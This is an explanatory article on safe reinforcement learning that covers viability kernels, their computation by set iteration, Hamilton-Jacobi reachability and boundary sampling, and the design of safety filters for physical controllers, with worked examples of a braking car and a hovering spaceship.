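# Safe sets, viability kernels and safety filters for reinforcement learning agents

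## Why is it not enough for an agent to avoid failure states?

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can. When the agent controls a car, a walking robot or a gas turbine, some outcomes are unacceptable however much reward comes with them. Safe reinforcement learning tries to rule those outcomes out, both during and after training. One of its central concepts is the viability kernel, the set of all states from which an agent can still avoid failure forever. The kernel is usually smaller than the set of non-failure states, because momentum, weak actuators or outside forces can make a failure certain well before it happens.

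At each step the agent observes a state, which holds everything needed to predict what can happen next (for a car, its position and speed), and chooses an action, such as how hard to brake. The rule by which it chooses is its policy: an action, or a probability for each action, for every state. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, write this in the standard form of a Markov decision process, a tuple (S, A, P, r, γ). S and A are the sets of states and actions, P gives the probability of each next state, r is the reward function and γ is the discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the present state and action and not on the history before them. The agent maximises its expected return,

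r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

with γ between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of its face value.

Safety is defined by a set of forbidden states, the failure set F. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2024) gives the examples of a vehicle leaving the highway and a drone falling out of the sky. All states outside F form the constraint set. The agent must never enter F, and this requirement is not discounted over time, so a crash at step 10,000 violates it just as much as a crash at step 10.

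### A car that can no longer stop

Suppose a car is d metres from a wall and driving straight at it at v metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by at most 5 m/s². The failure set contains every state with d < 0, where the car has gone into the wall. The constraint set contains every state with d ≥ 0, at any speed. Under full braking the car takes v/5 seconds to stop and averages half its initial speed, so it covers v²/10 metres. It can stop in time if v²/10 is at most d. Derajić (2026) works through the same problem in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* for a robot with any maximal deceleration ū, where the braking distance is v²/(2ū).

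Suppose the car is 20 metres from the wall. At 10 m/s it needs 10 metres to stop. At 16 m/s it needs 25.6 metres, so it can no longer avoid a collision, even though it has hit nothing and still satisfies every constraint. If it brakes fully from that instant, it hits the wall 1.7 seconds later at about 7.5 m/s. The highest speed from which it can stop in time is √200, or about 14.1 m/s.

The faster car will hit the wall however it brakes. Let the margin m = d − v²/10 be the distance that would remain in front of the car if it braked fully to a stop. When the car brakes at a rate b between 0 and 5, the margin changes at the rate −v(1 − b/5). Full braking keeps the margin constant and gentler braking shrinks it, so the margin never grows while the car moves toward the wall. A car with a negative margin therefore keeps a negative margin until it hits. If the margin is zero or more, the car can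 preserve it by braking fully, and stops in front of the wall.

Now suppose a programmer forbids only actions that would put the car inside the wall at the next step, and the controller acts every tenth of a second. At 16 m/s the car covers 1.6 metres per step. Coasting passes the check until the wall is about 1.6 metres away, when the car would need about 24 metres more to stop. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, reject the one-step check because the action that caused a violation may lie many steps before it. When they repaired a learned controller that steers a simulated car past two obstacles, most of their searches for a safe continuation (1,358) covered a single step, but 88 had to cover two steps and 7 had to cover three. How far back the decisive action lies depends on the system's momentum relative to the length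 of a control step. For a slow robot with strong brakes, a one-step check may be nearly enough.

### Safe sets and the viability kernel

The braking argument has a general form. A set of states is controlled-invariant if the agent has, in every state of the set, some action that leads to another state of the set. Write s′ = f(s, a) for the state that follows when the agent takes action a in state s, with no randomness for now. A set Ω is controlled-invariant if

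for every s in Ω there is an action a with f(s, a) in Ω.

Invariance is a condition on a single step, but the agent can apply it again after each step and so remain in Ω forever. This makes it useful because, as Hsu and colleagues point out, nobody can check infinitely many future steps one by one.

A safe set is a controlled-invariant set that contains no failure state. The viability kernel Ω\* is the largest safe set. A largest one exists because the union of two safe sets is again safe: each state in the union already has an action that keeps it inside its own part. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, define the kernel directly through trajectories:

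Ω\* = { s : some policy, started in s, keeps the state outside F at all times }.

Both definitions give the same set. For the car, it contains every state with d ≥ 0 in which the car stands still or moves away from the wall, and every state in which it approaches the wall at a speed v with v²/10 ≤ d. Deriving the formula for this boundary takes one line of algebra, but most robots have no such formula, so engineers need algorithms to compute the set.

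An action a is viable in a state s if it keeps the next state f(s, a) inside the kernel Ω\*. If transitions are random, Oh and colleagues require every next state with nonzero probability to lie in Ω\*. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls an action "kernel-preserving" if it keeps the next state in the kernel under every disturbance.

Whether an action is viable depends on the state. At 20 metres and 10 m/s, the car can safely coast for a tenth of a second, or even accelerate a little. At 20 metres and 14 m/s, it is still inside the kernel, with 40 centimetres to spare, but one step of coasting would leave it 18.6 metres from the wall with a stopping distance of 19.6 metres. Only braking at about 3.6 m/s² or harder is viable there. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) groups pairs of a viable state and a non-viable action into a "critical set".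 The agent makes its mistake when it takes one of these actions, before the collision happens.

Every safe set lies inside the kernel, and the kernel lies inside the constraint set:

Ω ⊆ Ω\* ⊆ S ∖ F.

The constraint set is a safe set only if the agent can always hold its position or retreat in time. A board-game piece that may skip its turn can do this as long as nothing else on the board moves. But a car that is 20 metres from an obstacle and approaching it at 16 m/s is still in the constraint set, and no sequence of actions will keep it there.

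Safe sets smaller than the viability kernel are easy to find, but many are useless. For example, the states in which the car stands still in front of the wall form a safe set, because the car stays in it by never moving. Hsu and colleagues remark that some customers might return such a robot. They also recall prototype self-driving cars that failed to merge onto a moderately busy highway and took the off-ramp instead. Other safe sets let the car move but restrict it more than necessary. A designer who plans for half the real braking power gets the safe set v²/5 ≤ d, which limits the car to 10 m/s at 20 metres from the wall, although it could still stop in time from 14.1 m/s. A safety filter (a mechanism that corrects an agent's dangerous actions) should therefore use the largest safe set, or something close to it, to decide when to step in.

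### Worst case, probability and budget

So far the car has behaved exactly as its equations predict. Real systems also face disturbances, which are inputs the agent does not choose, such as wind, worn brakes or errors in the model. If w is the disturbance, the next state is s′ = f(s, a, w). The meaning of "avoiding failure" now depends on how an engineer treats w, and three requirements are common.

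Robust safety allows no failure under any disturbance within a known set W:

sₜ ∉ F for all t, whatever values w₀, w₁, … take in W.

Suppose the car's brakes deliver anything from 4 to 5 m/s², depending on the road. The robust kernel must be computed for 4 m/s², so the stopping distance becomes v²/8 and the highest viable speed at 20 metres from the wall drops from 14.1 to about 12.6 m/s. In return, a car that starts inside this kernel and takes only viable actions never hits the wall, provided the disturbance stays in W. Wider bounds on the disturbance make the kernel smaller, and if the brakes might deliver nothing, it contains only states in which the car is standing still or moving away from the wall.

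Probabilistic safety allows a failure with probability at most δ:

P(sₜ ∉ F for all t) ≥ 1 − δ.

Suppose the weak grip of 4 m/s² occurs on one approach in a hundred. With δ = 0.01, the car may then approach from 20 metres at 14 m/s. When the grip is weak, it needs 24.5 metres to stop and crashes, but the requirement is still met. Hsu and colleagues stress that for any δ above zero, catastrophic failures can occur even when every modelling assumption is correct. With δ = 0, the condition is the same as the robust one, as long as the probability distribution covers all of W.

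The period over which δ applies matters a good deal. Some methods bound the chance of failure at each step instead of over the whole run. If each step has an independent one in a thousand chance of failure, the chance of failing within a thousand steps is 63%. Other methods bound the chance of failure only up to a finite horizon. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines its kernel by a probability of at least 1 − δ of staying out of failure for T steps. The doomed car at 16 m/s would pass such a test with a horizon of one second and fail it with a horizon of two. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that these finite-horizon sets shrink toward the true kernel as the horizon grows, so a short horizon can classify unsafe states as safe.

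The requirement most familiar in reinforcement learning is an expected-cost budget. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost c to the reward, typically 1 for each step spent in a failure state, and asks for the highest return subject to

E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ B.

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) builds its account of the whole field on this formulation. Because the formulation limits only the average over runs, it excludes very little on a single run. Without discounting, a budget of B = 1 allows a robot to scrape along a wall for one step in every run, or for a hundred steps in one run out of a hundred. Discounting loosens the limit further. With γ = 0.99, a failure at step 500 adds less than 0.007 to the discounted total, so a policy that fails for one step at that point in every run stays within a budget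 of 0.01.

If every failure has a positive cost, an expected-cost budget of zero allows failure only with probability zero. Oh and colleagues describe their zero-failure problem as this limiting case. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) surveys methods for constraints that must hold at every state. Such constraints are much closer to what the viability kernel expresses than constraints on an average over runs.

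None of the three is right for every machine. Hsu and colleagues consider probabilistic guarantees adequate for a robot vacuum cleaner, where rare bumps do little harm, but poorly suited to self-driving cars, where the dangerous events are the improbable ones that a statistical assessment tends to miss. A common objection to worst-case guarantees is that absolute safety is impossible. Hsu and colleagues reply that these guarantees are not absolute, since each rules out a specified kind of failure only under stated conditions, which include the set W. This seems right, but choosing W is then the difficulty, because the mathematics does not determine how bad road conditions can get.

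### Origins and names

Control theorists had the central idea by the early 1970s. In *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes*, Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971) studied how feedback control can guarantee that a system stays in a given region despite disturbances. Bertsekas (1972) extended the question to all future time in *Infinite-Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control*. He called a region "strongly reachable" if, from every starting point in it, a controller can keep the state inside forever despite every possible disturbance. He proved that if a controller can do this from at least one starting point in a region, the region contains a largest strongly reachable subset. When the region is the constraint set, that subset is the robust version of the viability kernel.

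The term "viability" comes from viability theory, which the French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed from the mid-1970s with economies and biological evolution in mind, systems that no one fully controls or can predict. *A Nontechnical Presentation of Viability Theory* (Aubin, 1982) contrasts it with optimal control, which presupposes a decision maker who knows enough about the future to attach a cost to each course of events. Viability theory instead selects all the trajectories that satisfy the constraints at every instant. Aubin's worked example was a market in which prices keep consumers from using more goods than are available. He thought it was still too early for the theory to be "applied" in the engineering sense.

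In *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2008), an early paper on this problem from industry, Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues wanted to train a controller for gas turbines without damaging one. Without citing viability theory, they called a state "supercritical" if no policy can guarantee that a fatal transition never follows. In their simulated turbine, more fuel earns more reward, but at high output the combustion chamber starts to hum, and the humming can grow until it does damage. By their equations, arriving at a fuel level of 0.9 with humming at 4 earns a reward of about 2.7, more than twice the average of the optimal policy. Yet the controller can lower the fuel by only 0.05 per step. Even if it starts at once, humming rises to 6.8 and then to 10.9, where the reward is about −2, and any reward below −1 counts as fatal. An agent that judged its safety by its current reward would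 rate the first state among the best it had seen, even though it could no longer avoid failure.

About a decade later, research on robots brought in viability theory by name. *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) applies the viability kernel to pairs of states and actions, and *A Learnable Safety Measure* (2019) applies it to robots that learn directly on their hardware, where each fall wastes time and may break something.

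Because researchers came to the subject from so many directions, they never settled on a shared vocabulary, and Hsu and colleagues blame this fragmentation for the occasional reinvention of existing ideas. Control theorists call the viability kernel the maximal controlled-invariant set. Kresse and colleagues note that it is also the winning region of a safety game, in which the controller plays against its environment. Derajić prefers "maximal safe set". Kresse and colleagues call the states outside it the "losing set", Massiani and colleagues call them the "unviability kernel", and roboticists call them "inevitable collision states" when the collision has not yet happened. "Safe state" is the term most likely to mislead. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* uses it for every state outside the failure set, including that of the car 20 metres from the wall at 16 m/s, which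 Hsu and colleagues would call unsafe.

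## How is the viability kernel computed when the dynamics are known?

If engineers know the transition function f, they can find the viability kernel by elimination. The standard method is the viability kernel algorithm, which the mathematician Patrick Saint-Pierre published in 1994. It starts with all non-failure states and keeps deleting those from which no action leads back into the remaining set. Liniger and Lygeros (2017), in *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory*, state it in two lines, which in the notation used here read:

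K₀ = S ∖ F

Kₙ₊₁ = { s in Kₙ : some action a has f(s, a) in Kₙ }

K₁ contains the states from which the agent can avoid failure for one step, K₂ contains those from which it can avoid failure for two steps, and so on. The algorithm stops when a round deletes no states.

At that point every remaining state has an action that leads to another remaining state, so the set is controlled-invariant. Since it contains no failure state, it is a safe set. It is also the largest one, because the algorithm never deletes a state that belongs to any safe set. To see this, let Ω be any safe set. Ω lies inside K₀. If Ω lies inside Kₙ, then each state in Ω has an action that leads back into Ω, and therefore into Kₙ, so the next round deletes none of them.

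With finitely many states, the algorithm must stop, because every round except the last deletes at least one state. The appendix to *A Learnable Safety Measure* gives a tighter bound of n rounds, where n is the number of doomed states. An agent in a doomed state can't visit the same state twice before it fails, because it could then repeat the loop forever and would not be doomed. It therefore fails within n steps, so n rounds are enough to delete every doomed state.

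With infinitely many states, the deletions may never end. The kernel is then the intersection of all the sets Kₙ, if the constraint set is closed and the dynamics are sufficiently regular. As *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models* (2009) points out, every Kₙ contains the kernel, so stopping early can leave in states from which the system must eventually violate the constraints, as can using a short horizon.

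### A spaceship with five states

*A Learnable Safety Measure* includes a model small enough to solve by hand. A spaceship hovers at one of four heights, which are states 1 to 4 from the top down, and state 5 is a crash. At each step the ship can fire its thrusters at one of two levels or leave them off. Gravity is stronger near the ground. In state 4 all three actions end in a crash. In state 3 one action keeps the ship where it is and the other two take it lower. In states 1 and 2 at least one action keeps the ship within states 1 to 3.

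The algorithm starts with K₀ = {1, 2, 3, 4}. The first round deletes state 4, where the ship has not crashed but every action leads to the failure state 5, and leaves K₁ = {1, 2, 3}. In the second round, each remaining state still has an action that leads to a state in K₁, so nothing changes and the kernel is {1, 2, 3}. State 3 belongs to the kernel even though a ship there can never climb back to 1 or 2, because viability requires only that the ship can stay out of failure.

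Suppose the thrusters are weaker, and the action that held the ship at 3 drops it to 4 instead. The first round would keep state 3, since state 4 is still in K₀. The second round would delete state 3, because the first round removed state 4. Deletions spread backward from the failure set by one step per round, so a system with a lot of momentum needs many rounds.

### From a few states to a grid

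Positions and speeds are continuous, so a computer has to replace them with a grid of points. The state that follows a grid point almost never falls exactly on another one, so Saint-Pierre enlarged the set of possible next states until it always contains a grid point. The method can therefore treat a grid point as reachable when the controller can only get near it. *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017) notes that the computed kernel generally includes some states outside the true one, although their share falls as the grid becomes finer.

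Liniger and Lygeros made the computation conservative by treating the grid error as a disturbance. If a state lies at most r from its grid point and the dynamics stretch distances by a factor of at most L, the two next states under the same action are at most Lr apart. Each round retains a grid point only if, for every error up to Lr, some action keeps the next state in the set. Every state in the cell around a retained point then has a viable action too.

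One test used miniature race cars about 10 cm long on a track 37 cm wide. The planning model has four state variables: two for position, one for heading, and one for the current combination of speed and steering. With grid points 4 cm apart, the grid has 65.5 million points, and computing Saint-Pierre's version of the kernel took five hours. With points 3 cm apart, the grid has 157 million points, and the computation took twelve hours. The more cautious version took 44 hours on the first grid and 110 hours on the second. Only about 35% of the grid points on the track belonged to the kernel.

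In simulation, the finer of Saint-Pierre's two kernels also reduced the average lap time from 8.77 seconds without a kernel to 8.39. The planner's median computing time fell from 44 milliseconds to 0.9 because it no longer examined paths that led out of the kernel. The car was off the track for 10 of 10,000 time steps without a kernel and for between 0 and 6 with one. Some violations remained because the kernel was computed from the simplified planning model, while the simulated car followed a more detailed one.

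### The safety value function

The set iteration gives a yes or a no for each state. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, the other classical method, gives a number that also tells how much room is left. It needs a margin function g that is negative in the failure set and non-negative outside it. A common choice is the signed distance to failure: for the braking car, the distance to the wall. Hsu and colleagues give the recursion for a horizon of H steps. It starts from V_H(s) = g(s) and works backward in time:

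V_k(s) = min{ g(s), max over a of min over w of V_{k+1}(f(s, a, w)) }

V_{k+1}(f(s, a, w)) is the value of the next state if the agent takes action a and the disturbance is w. The inner minimum gives the value under the worst disturbance for each action, and the maximum gives the highest of these worst-case values over all actions. The outer minimum is the smaller of that result and the present margin g(s). V_k(s) is therefore the smallest margin between step k and the horizon if the agent acts optimally under the worst-case disturbances.

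This is a game between two players. Rufus Isaacs, who founded the theory of such games at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, distinguished "games of kind", which one side wins, from "games of degree", which have a numerical score. Whether a pursuer catches an evader is a game of kind. It becomes a game of degree if the score is the closest distance between them, and a strategy that is optimal for the score is also optimal for winning. The safety value function likewise turns the question of whether the agent fails into a numerical score. Because the maximum is outside the minimum, the agent must choose its action before the disturbance responds, as a drone must when it cannot foresee the next gust. In the race-car grid, the controller could choose second because the "disturbance" was the car's position within a cell, which the controller could measure.

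As the horizon grows, V_k settles, typically after finitely many steps, at a function V that no longer depends on k. The states with V(s) ≥ 0 form the viability kernel. If V(s) ≥ 0, the outer minimum guarantees that g(s) ≥ 0, so the agent has not failed. It also guarantees an action after which V is at least as large as before, whatever the disturbance does, and the agent can repeat this argument at every later step. Conversely, if the agent can avoid failure forever, its margin never becomes negative, and neither does V. The best avoiding policy follows directly:

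π\*(s) = the action a that maximises min over w of V(f(s, a, w))

For the spaceship, let g be 4, 3, 2 and 1 in states 1 to 4 and −1 in the crash. In state 4 every action leads to −1, so V(4) = min{1, −1} = −1. In state 3 the ship can hold its height, so V(3) = min{2, 2} = 2. From states 1 and 2 it can avoid dropping below state 3, so their values are at least 2. The states with a non-negative value are again 1, 2 and 3.

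An ordinary value function in reinforcement learning adds up rewards, while V takes the smallest margin along a path. Suppose one path has the margins 5, 5, −1, 5, 5, where −1 is a crash, and another has 1, 1, 1, 1, 1. The sums are 19 and 5, so an agent that maximised the sum would choose the path with the crash. The smallest margins are −1 and 1, so V ranks the safe path higher. The recursion for V also has no discount factor, though learning methods usually add one.

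The name comes from the continuous-time version, in which f gives the rate of change of the state and V solves a partial differential equation of Hamilton–Jacobi type:

0 = min{ g(s) − V(s, t), ∂V/∂t + max over a of min over w of ∇V · f(s, a, w) }

Either the worst moment is now and V equals g, or it lies ahead and V stays constant while both players play optimally. The sign convention varies between papers. Ganai, Gao and Herbert's 2024 survey, *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, measures the violation instead of the margin, so a positive value marks a state from which failure is unavoidable, and the agent minimises it.

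### Why grids stop at about six dimensions

Both methods must visit every grid point, and the number of points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At 100 points per dimension, the grid has 10,000 points for two variables, 100 million for four and 10¹² for six. Storing one four-byte number per point for six variables takes four terabytes. An industrial arm with six joints has twelve state variables, an angle and a speed for each joint, so its grid would have 10²⁴ points. Hsu et al. and Ganai et al. both put the practical limit at six state variables.

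Even below the limit, the computation can take days. *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2026) computed a value function for a simulated race car with three state variables, which took over 38 hours on a workstation with a high-end graphics card. A vehicle with six state variables required a coarser grid, and the computation still took over 115 hours. Using the resulting controller, the vehicle crashed before finishing three laps because interpolation between the widely spaced grid points was too inaccurate.

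Faster hardware helps with small systems. *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly, 2026) presents a solver for graphics processors that handles two to four dimensions quickly enough to run while the robot moves, so it can update the result when the wind changes. But at 100 grid points per dimension, a computer 100 times faster can handle only one more dimension.

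### Splitting the system and using simpler shapes

Some systems can be split into smaller ones. In *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems*, Chen, Herbert and colleagues (2016) do this for a car that drives at constant speed and can only steer. Its state consists of x, y and the heading. The changes in x and y both depend on the heading but not on each other, so they solve one problem in x and heading and another in y and heading. At 100 points per dimension, this requires two grids of 10,000 points instead of one with a million.

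Suppose the obstacle is a rectangle, so the car hits it when x is in one range and y is in another. Every way of steering puts the car in the rectangle at time T if and only if every way of steering puts x in its range and every way of steering puts y in its range at that time. The overlap of the two smaller sets is therefore exact. This holds for a collision at one given time, but it can fail for a collision at any time up to T, because x and y may enter their ranges at different moments. Chen and colleagues prove separate conditions for that case. They applied the method to models of quadrotor drones with six and ten state variables. With disturbances, the result can be slightly too cautious.

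When a system does not separate into independent parts, engineers can still split it by treating a variable from one part as a disturbance to the other. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) explains that the resulting error can be kept conservative. This makes the safe set smaller, because the computation assumes that the missing variable always takes its worst value.

Linear systems need no grid at all. If s′ = Ms + Na + w and the limits on states, actions and disturbances are flat-sided shapes (polytopes), then every Kₙ is a polytope too, and a computer can store it as a list of faces or corners. One robust round of the algorithm becomes

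Kₙ₊₁ = { s in K₀ : Ms is in (Kₙ ⊖ W) ⊕ (−NA) }

The operation ⊖ W removes every point that some disturbance could push out of Kₙ. The operation ⊕ (−NA) then adds every point that some action can bring back. This fails in high dimensions because, as *A sampling-based approach to scalable constraint satisfaction in linear sampled-data systems* (2014) explains, the number of corners grows quickly with every round and converting corners to faces becomes intractable.

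Vinod, Weiss and Di Cairano (2024), in *Projection-free computation of robust controllable sets with constrained zonotopes*, avoid this by describing the same shapes as constrained zonotopes. A constrained zonotope is a slice through a cube, usually one with more dimensions than the state, mapped linearly into the state space. Adding or intersecting two of them only requires stacking their matrices. The operation ⊖ has no exact form that is quick to compute, so they approximate its result from the inside. For a linear system with 100 state variables, they computed in under 15 seconds a set of states from which the system can reach a goal region in 20 steps, whatever the disturbance. If the goal region is itself a robust safe set, these states are safe forever. They apply the method to a spacecraft approaching a lunar station, which must still be able to turn away if its thrusters partly fail.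 However, the speed depends on the system being linear, and the equations of a robot arm are far from linear.

### Sampling the boundary

For robot arms, *VBOC* (Viability-Boundary Optimal Control; La Rocca, Saveriano and Del Prete, 2023) computes only the boundary of the kernel. The method picks a random pose of the arm and a random direction of motion, then uses optimisation to find the highest initial speed in that direction from which the arm can still come to rest without exceeding its limits on joint angle, speed and torque. The resulting state lies on the boundary even if the solver finds only a local optimum, because if a slightly higher speed were also viable, the solver could have improved its answer. The method keeps increasing the time allowed for stopping until the highest speed no longer rises.

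If an arm's motors can hold it still against gravity in every pose, then whenever it can stop safely from one speed, it can also stop safely from any lower speed in the same direction by following the same path more slowly. The boundary is therefore enough to describe the whole kernel, and it can be written as one function φ(q, d), the highest viable speed for pose q and direction d. A neural network learns this function from the computed examples and needs no examples of unviable states.

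La Rocca and colleagues compared VBOC with two other methods on simulated pendulums of one, two and three links. The first, active learning, tests sampled states for viability and concentrates on the most informative ones. The second, a Hamilton–Jacobi method, fits a neural network at each backward step. The table gives the root-mean-square error in the highest viable speed, in radians per second, for joints limited to 10 radians per second.

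| State variables | VBOC | Active learning | Hamilton–Jacobi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 4.0 |

With two variables, VBOC took 13 seconds, against 22 and 117 for the other methods. With six, active learning took six hours to reach an accuracy that VBOC reached in under 30 minutes. The Hamilton–Jacobi method could use only 12 points per dimension with six variables, and its error of 4.0 makes the result useless. VBOC's error on new states was also about twice its error on the training data at six variables.

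The method has stricter requirements than the grid algorithms. It needs smooth dynamics, which excludes hard contact with the floor or a wall, and a motor at every joint. It also assumes that a state is viable only if the arm can come to rest from it. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is not true of every system. For example, an aircraft can remain viable by circling forever without coming to rest. For such a system, the method would find a safe set smaller than the kernel.

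The computation time of VBOC still grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Lunardi and colleagues extended the method to arms that must avoid obstacles and used it on a six-joint arm, but they let only four joints move, which leaves eight state variables. Generating 600,000 boundary points took about ten hours on 32 processor cores.

The network can also overestimate the speed from which the arm can stop, which is dangerous. To counter this, Lunardi and colleagues lower every predicted speed by a fixed percentage. This removes many unviable states but does not guarantee a safe set, because staying safe from a remaining state may require moving through viable states that were also removed. In 400 simulated reaching tasks, their most reliable controller failed less than 2% of the time once the reduction exceeded 30%. A controller that ignored the learned set, and accepted only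 plans that ended at rest within its short planning horizon, never failed. However, its combined measure of distance from the target and control effort was more than 30% above the optimum, compared with 15 to 18% for the controllers that used the learned set.

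## How does a safety filter keep an agent inside a safe set?

A safety filter keeps an agent inside a safe set by checking the action that the task policy proposes at every control step and replacing it if necessary. Hsu and colleagues divide every safety filter into a monitor, a fallback policy and an intervention rule. The monitor tests whether the proposed action is safe, either by looking up a stored value or by simulating what would follow. The fallback policy, such as full braking, gets the agent out of danger. The intervention rule determines what the filter does when the monitor rejects an action. Some filters switch to the fallback policy, while others search for an acceptable action close to the proposed one.

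Aerospace engineers call this arrangement "run-time assurance". As Hobbs, Mote and colleagues explain in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a learned controller is often too complex to prove safe. With a filter, engineers can focus the proof on the monitor and the fallback, which are usually much simpler, and they don't have to repeat it each time they retrain the task policy.

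### Why a safe fallback is enough

Let B be the set of states from which the fallback policy would avoid failure forever if it took over at once and kept control, whatever the disturbance does within its bounds W. The monitor has to satisfy one condition:

it accepts action a in state s only if f(s, a, w) is in B for every w in W.

The monitor must never accept an action that could take the agent out of B, but it may reject harmless ones. In the simplest filters, the fallback acts whenever the monitor rejects the proposed action. The general theorem of Hsu and colleagues implies that an agent with such a filter never fails if it starts in B, whatever its task policy proposes.

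Suppose the agent is in B. If the monitor accepts the proposed action, the next state is in B by the condition above. If the monitor rejects it, the fallback acts instead. The fallback would avoid failure forever from the current state, so it would also avoid it from the next state, which is therefore in B. The same argument applies at every later step, so the agent never leaves B and, since B contains no failure state, never enters one.

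This argument holds for any task policy, including a half-trained network, a human pilot or a program that steers at obstacles on purpose. The fallback may never have to act, because the filter only preserves the option of using it. An intervention rule may also choose an action other than the task policy's or the fallback's, as long as the monitor accepts it. But a cautious monitor may reject every action in some state, including the fallback's. The filter should then apply the fallback anyway, because the previous step already established that the fallback is safe from that state.

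The fallback keeps the agent inside B, so B is a safe set and lies within the viability kernel. B equals the kernel only if the fallback can avoid failure from every state in which some policy can. A worse fallback makes B smaller, so the filter has to intervene earlier. The guarantee also requires that the agent starts in B, that disturbances stay within W, and that the filter finishes its computation before the next action is due.

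### The braking car with a filter

If engineers have already computed the safety value function V, the monitor needs to check only the value of the next state. With π\* as the best avoiding policy, the filter φ is

φ(s, a) = a, if min over w of V(f(s, a, w)) ≥ 0

φ(s, a) = π\*(s), otherwise.

This is the least-restrictive filter, because it overrides only actions that could take the agent out of the kernel. For the car in front of the wall, the kernel has a formula, so the filter can check directly whether the stopping distance v²/10 exceeds the remaining distance d. Suppose the controller acts every 0.1 seconds, the car can accelerate or brake at up to 5 m/s², and the task policy always outputs maximum acceleration. The table gives the result of one step from 20 metres.

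| Speed before | Action | Speed after | Distance left | Distance needed to stop | Viable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | accelerate | 10.5 m/s | 18.98 m | 11.03 m | yes |
| 14 m/s | accelerate | 14.5 m/s | 18.58 m | 21.03 m | no |
| 14 m/s | brake | 13.5 m/s | 18.63 m | 18.23 m | yes |

At 10 m/s the filter lets the car accelerate, but at 14 m/s it blocks the same action and brakes, which preserves the car's 40-centimetre margin.

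If the car starts at 10 m/s and the task policy chooses full acceleration at every step, the filter allows the first four accelerations. The car is then moving at 12 m/s, with 15.6 metres left and 14.4 needed to stop. A fifth acceleration would leave 14.38 metres with 15.63 needed, so the filter brakes instead. The remaining margin of 1.2 metres is too small for another step of acceleration until the car has slowed to 5.5 m/s, thirteen steps later. The filter then allows one more acceleration before braking again, and the car stops 5 centimetres from the wall.

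### Rapid switching at the boundary

Braking in front of a wall only preserves the car's margin, so the filter intervenes for long stretches. If the fallback can restore the margin, control may switch between the agent and the fallback much faster. Suppose the road is clear, but the car must never exceed 15 m/s. At 14.8 m/s, accelerating for one step would take it to 15.3, so the filter brakes fully and the speed drops to 14.3. Accelerating is now safe and takes the car back to 14.8, where the filter brakes again, so the car alternates between full throttle and full braking every tenth of a second.

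Engineers call this chatter. It doesn't violate the safety requirement, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that it can wear out actuators and make the ride unpleasant. One remedy is hysteresis, where the filter returns control only after the agent has moved some way back inside the safe set. If the car has to slow to below 13 m/s before the agent regains control, it brakes for four steps and accelerates for four, so a full cycle takes 0.8 seconds instead of 0.2. The average speed falls from 14.55 to 13.8 m/s. Other filters blend the agent's action with the fallback action as the agent approaches the boundary, or stay in fallback mode until the agent meets a separate release condition. A control barrier function limits how fast the agent may approach the boundary, so the filter intervenes gradually.

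### Simulating the fallback instead of storing the kernel

The least-restrictive filter needs the kernel or its value function, which engineers can rarely compute for a system with more than about six state variables. Model predictive shielding, which Hsu and colleagues trace to work by Osbert Bastani, avoids computing either by testing the fallback in simulation at every step. The filter computes the state that would follow the proposed action and simulates the fallback from there for a fixed number of steps. It accepts the action if the simulated path avoids failure and ends in a small set that engineers already know to be safe. Otherwise it applies the fallback, which an earlier simulation has shown to be safe.

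For the car, the fallback is full braking, and the known safe set is the set of states where the car is stopped in front of the wall. When the car is 20 metres from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, the filter simulates one step of acceleration followed by full braking. The simulated car stops 2.1 seconds after braking begins, 7.95 metres from the wall, so the filter accepts the acceleration after computing only this one path, without computing the viability kernel.

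This method needs an accurate model, a fallback policy and a terminal safe set in which the fallback can keep the agent forever. Standing still works for most ground vehicles. Hobbs and colleagues suggest safe circular flight paths for aeroplanes and safe orbits for spacecraft. If obstacles move or the vehicle changes, engineers can update the simulation, whereas they would have to recompute a stored kernel.

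However, the filter rejects some viable actions, because it tests only one way of avoiding failure and there may be a better one. Suppose the fallback brakes at only 2.5 m/s², although the car can manage 5. At 10 m/s and 20 metres from the wall, the car would need all 20 metres to stop, so the filter would reject even coasting, which leaves 19. A short simulation also makes the filter reject viable actions. In one second of full braking the car loses at most 5 m/s, so a filter that simulates only one second of braking will never let the car go faster than 5 m/s, even if the wall is a kilometre away.

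Longer simulations remove this limit, but they take more computing time and give small errors in the model longer to grow. Engineers can also compute a larger terminal set in advance, which the fallback reaches sooner. If the terminal set is the whole kernel and the fallback is the best avoiding policy, the method becomes the least-restrictive filter again. The interval between checks along the path also matters, because checks a tenth of a second apart can miss a brief collision.

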